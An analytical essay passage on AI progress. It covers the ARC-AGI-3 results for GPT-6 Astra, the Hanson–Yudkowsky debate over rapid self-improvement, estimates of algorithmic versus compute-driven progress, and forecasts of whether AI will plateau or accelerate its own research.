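In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI found that turning on these two features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

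*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits Astra's near-perfect score to the harness, the software surrounding the model. This goes too far, because the harness preserved reasoning that the model had produced. People would also do worse if they forgot most of their thoughts after every move. But the score belongs to the model and its memory together, and the standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions.

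The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It measures efficiency by counting moves. For comparison, it first tested about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for their skill at puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, using its own memory features, took fewer moves than the median person who completed them on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

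Other measures of efficiency give a different result. Astra's best run cost about $19,000. The foundation paid people $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. It estimates that the energy a person's brain used in a session would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity.

Astra's result is strong evidence that a trained model can learn unfamiliar rules from little experience, which is part of what Chollet wanted to measure. His definition also accounts for what the system had before the test, which ARC-AGI-3 does not. Astra had already been trained on an enormous corpus that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders cannot tell how much practice on similar games it contained. The foundation's test therefore measures the efficiency of the finished model, while Patel's complaint is about the efficiency of the process that produced it, so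 the two are compatible.

The foundation also does not claim that Astra is AGI. The foundation's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, makes a similar point and expects the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The next test, ARC-AGI-4, will require coming up with new ideas as well as using known ones, and the foundation hopes to launch it in early 2027, according to Faisal.

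Some researchers come closer to Chollet's definition by restricting what a system learns before it attempts the older puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that started with random weights and trained for an hour and a half on the puzzles alone. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers the tests unsolved as measures of data efficiency if we exclude language models and systems that rely on large amounts of artificial data. Since then, a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, has reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

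The program Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* uses no neural network. It searches for short rules that explain the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. It needed very little experience, but its designers gave it pattern-finding tools suited to the puzzles, and these tools count as priors in Chollet's formula.

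## What each view implies for forecasts

People who disagree about where intelligence comes from often disagree about how fast it can grow. In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks, an event nicknamed "foom". Hanson also expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, but thought many companies would improve together.

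### A few insights or a great deal of knowledge

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson traces their disagreement to the size of the undiscovered insights about thinking. If a team found a powerful one and built an AI around it, the AI might find the next insight sooner than all the other teams combined, rebuild itself to use it, and repeat the process. Even if it started out knowing almost nothing, it could eventually learn so fast that within weeks it knew more than everyone else put together. But if ability comes mainly from a huge number of small pieces of knowledge scattered among people and companies, no team can collect them all in secret.

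Yudkowsky expected large insights partly because humans completely dominate chimpanzees, which suggests that differences in brain design matter a lot. Hanson replied that the human advantage was culture. Language let people accumulate discoveries and pass them on, while chimpanzees never had enough culture to benefit much from it. This is the corpus view applied to people, and it explains why engineers today can do more than people 10,000 years ago who had much the same brains. But a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not become an engineer, so the learner matters too.

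Hanson also relied on studies finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He cited the AI researcher Doug Lenat, who concluded from an early program called Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, and then built Cyc, an enormous database of facts. Hanson expected future superintelligences to owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources."

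Neither view settles whether one project could get far ahead of all others. A major insight helps every project if its discoverers publish it, as Google's researchers did with the transformer in 2017. If the important knowledge comes from private records, a single company could own it. A forecast about one project therefore also needs an assumption about what its rivals can copy.

#### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

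Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, that AlphaGo Zero's mastery of Go without human games supported his side of the debate with Hanson. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind discarded all of it and got a stronger program. In about two years, without an AI improving itself, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any of them. A single laboratory had done this with a simple design, although Hanson had expected progress to depend on components from many specialised companies. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

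Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most real problems need complicated combinations of tools, and the design of any one tool matters much less in solving them. He thought the best evidence would come from seeing how complex the strongest broad systems were.

The training method for language models is simple enough that Karpathy fit a working version into 200 lines of code, but the largest models need trillions of weights to store what they have learned. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. His description partly supports both views, because it credits both the training and the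 data.

Yudkowsky was right that a general learning method would beat knowledge people entered by hand. The leading language models do not depend on Cyc. Hanson was right that broad ability would take a vast amount of accumulated knowledge and computing power. On the question they were debating, Hanson's forecast has been more accurate so far. Several companies have models of similar ability, partly because they use similar designs and much of the same text. But the mechanism Yudkowsky described, in which AI does most of the research, is only now becoming possible to test.

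### How researchers divide up past progress

If Hanson is right about the ingredients, past progress should have come mainly from more computing power and better data. If large insights matter most, it should have come in jumps from new designs. Researchers can rarely test this directly. They usually have test scores for finished models and estimates of the number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. They calculate how much the extra computation should have improved the scores and attribute the rest of the improvement to "algorithmic progress".

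That remainder includes gains from better data. Suppose a company removes the spam from its corpus, and its next model reaches the old score with half the computation. The learning algorithm is the same, but the usual method counts this as a twofold algorithmic improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the gains as coming from "better algorithms or data", and acknowledges that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for them. Researchers still measure progress this way partly because they can count operations and tokens but have no standard unit for the quality of text.

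#### An estimate of sixfold a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made one of the broadest estimates. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests to place all the models on a single scale of capability, *C*. They then used the formula

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the number of operations in training, *k* is the benefit of extra computation, and *b* is everything else that makes a model better.

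To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family had the same algorithms and data but used different amounts of computation. The average was 0.168, so ten times as much computation adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of

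*e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

Leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year in total. By these figures, slightly more than half of the improvement came from better algorithms and data combined, and the rest came from extra computation.

The estimate is very uncertain. One Llama family alone gives a factor of 4, another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also left out models trained on a stronger model's answers, because the count of operations omits those used to create the stronger model. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the more basic problem that no scale of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so "half of the improvement" may mean something different on another scale.

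#### Gains that depend on scale

The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation in a small model as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network, at different scales. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on their work, reports that switching to transformers brought a huge advantage, which grows as models get larger.

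Suppose a new design needs half as much computation as the old one in a small experiment, and a fiftieth as much in a run a million times larger. A company that adopts the design at the small scale and spends years increasing its budget to reach the larger one will appear to make 25-fold algorithmic progress in that time, even if its researchers find no further improvements. This apparent progress will stop if the budget stops growing.

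Gundlach and colleagues also found that several improvements together can save less computation than their separate effects suggest. Two changes that each halve the computation might together reduce it to a third rather than a quarter. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older algorithm researchers use for comparison, as the joint view predicts. An earlier study estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that this total may be ten times too high, which would lower the rate to about 2.0 times a year.

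These results give some support to Yudkowsky, because one design change seems to have mattered far more than most others. They also support Hanson, because that change had its full effect only once companies could afford enormous training runs.

#### Kaplan's figures

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run.

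According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. But it covers only one training run, and companies also use computation to run experiments and generate artificial data. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The figure also applies to most of the models, not all, so the largest may have used more. Because it compares capability only with computation, it doesn't distinguish better algorithms from better data, so Patel's claim that data explains most recent progress could also be true.

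Kaplan also compared how well OpenAI's models predicted text after pretraining with how capable they were when finished. 机器之心 gives these figures, in which a lower loss means better prediction:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at prediction, so most of the 22-point gain came from later training. This is good evidence that the pretraining corpus does not determine a model's ability. The later training also required problems for the models to practise on, so the result does not show that data stopped mattering.

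Forecasts of capability based on pretraining loss can be badly wrong. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Improvement in capability scores sped up much less.

### Human data as a ceiling

A common forecast is that language models will plateau near human level because they learn from people. This forecast assumes that a model gets its abilities by imitating examples, and that imitation can never produce anything better than the examples.

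The assumption that a model cannot surpass the players it imitates is false as a general rule, because some chess models outplayed everyone whose games they had learned from. But a model that learned from better players did not outplay them, so imitation produces a stronger player only under certain conditions.

Leading models no longer learn only by imitation. They also learn through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a correct solution earns a reward even if nobody has written one like it. The proofs of 2026 went further than people had on those problems. Anyone who still expects a limit has to explain why it will lie above that level.

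"Near human level" is also ambiguous. A corpus contains the work of specialists in every field. If a model equalled each of them in their own field and surpassed none, it would still have far more expertise than any one person, and companies could run thousands of copies of it.

The forecast depends on the strongest version of the corpus view, at least for language models. Silver and Sutton reject that view as an account of learning in general, but make a similar forecast about systems that rely on human data. A weaker forecast, that progress will be slower where success is hard to check, doesn't depend on how we divide credit between the data and the learning procedure. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but a company may wait ten years to find out whether its strategy was good, and even then luck may explain the result.

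### The supply of practice

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, forecasts a different limit. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that this would quickly lead to superintelligence in every field. The argument has four premises:

1. Models, like people, master most skills only by practising them.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have no suitable data for a model to practise on.
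3. Learning more from each example does not help when no relevant examples exist.
4. Simulations and artificial data cannot fill the gap.

Reed concludes that AI will have to acquire most skills slowly, through use in the real economy. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. An AI that improved itself in isolation would therefore get better at tests but might not get better at anything else.

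Reed's evidence that models need practice is that developers seem to add skills one at a time. Mechanize, a company that makes training tasks, describes an engineer spending a week on a task that corrects a single failure. As of May 2026, Reed had seen no convincing evidence that reinforcement learning on one skill carried over widely to others. GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken this premise, because the model learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. But those games have fixed rules and clear goals, and Reed is more concerned with tasks such as running a large company.

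The claim about missing data is stronger. Public code records programming itself, while a book about negotiation only describes negotiating. Reed compares training on such descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. The comparison goes too far for office work, because emails, drafts and recorded meetings show people doing their jobs. Most of those records are private, though, so AI companies would need cooperation from the records' owners, who Reed thinks have more power than they realise.

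The premise about learning more from each example is true if there are no relevant examples, but that is rare. Diplomats negotiate with people they have never met, and their earlier experience helps. An AI that needs 10,000 negotiations to become an expert and takes part in 100 a year will need a century. If it learned a hundred times as much from each one, it would need a year. It would still need real experience, but better learning could make the delay short.

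Reed gives two reasons for doubting simulations. First, a poor test rewards the wrong thing. On one programming test, for example, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Second, nobody can simulate what customers will want if the customers do not know yet. The data processing inequality supports this, since no calculation can reveal a preference that has left no trace in the data. However, many useful skills do not depend on such preferences. A laboratory can generate unlimited mathematics problems for an AI to practise on, and a simulator of a machine only has to be accurate enough for what the AI learns to work on the real machine.

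Critics can also reply that an AI might first learn how to learn, then pick up everything else quickly once people start using it. Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. The experiments in which a network learned from random programs and then predicted real text and images suggest that artificial problems can partly replace real ones, but they do not show that artificial problems are enough.

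This argument requires only the joint view's claim that a better procedure cannot fully replace missing data, plus evidence that skills transfer poorly. It does not require the corpus view, because the missing practice could consist entirely of an AI's own attempts, without human examples. Silver and Sutton also insist on real experience. The conclusion also depends on how widely companies already use AI. If most industries use models before AI automates its own research, much of the practice that Reed calls for will already be under way.

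### AI that speeds up its own progress

The opposite forecast is that AI will find better ways to train AI, and each improvement will bring the next one sooner. For this to happen, large improvements must still be possible, AI must be able to find them, and its growing ability must more than make up for the growing difficulty of the research.

Suppose AI does the research that improves AI, the first improvement takes 12 months, and each one after that takes 80% as long as the last. Any number of improvements would then take less than 12 / (1 − 0.8), or 60 months, in total, so progress would become explosive until something else limited it. If each improvement instead took 10% longer than the last, progress would slow down even though AI was still doing the research. We therefore can't tell which case we are in just from knowing that AI is improving AI.

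Kaplan's figures are good evidence that large gains have been possible without much larger training runs. They are weaker evidence that AI could keep finding such gains with a fixed supply of computing power, because some earlier improvements helped only at larger scales and researchers need computers to test their ideas.

AI can already do much of the engineering, but faster engineering does not speed up overall progress by the same amount. If programming takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous only doubles the project's speed. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the work, experiments also need computing power, and better algorithms account for only perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

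#### Evidence of a speed-up

A company could rely heavily on AI for its research and still progress no faster than before. If research became twice as hard and AI made researchers twice as productive, progress would continue at the same rate, but would halve without AI. The forecast depends on progress accelerating, so a company's rate of progress is better evidence than how much work the company gives to AI.

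Anthropic seems to have sped up. METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders cannot properly check this finding. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

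Anthropic's recent speed-up may instead be a one-time benefit of using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way, and that Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited AI research assistants for OpenAI's change, because they were not good enough then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A further speed-up at either company, without another new training method to explain it, would be much better evidence that AI is accelerating its own development.

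#### Which view this forecast needs

Forecasts of rapid self-improvement depend on whether AI can improve the ingredient that is currently holding progress back. They seem to need the procedure view because they are usually about AI discovering better algorithms, but AI can also improve data by filtering text, writing practice problems and building the programs that check answers. Someone who credits the corpus for nearly all of a model's intelligence could therefore still expect rapid self-improvement. Crediting the procedure is also compatible with expecting slow progress, if testing each new procedure takes months on thousands of processors.

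Even rapid self-improvement would not guarantee that one project outran the rest of the world, because its rivals would be using AI in the same way. But a fixed lead in time would matter more. If everyone's progress speeds up fourfold, a company six months ahead has a lead equal to two years of progress at the old rate. Hanson could then be right that companies improve together, while the leader still gained the kind of advantage Yudkowsky worried about.
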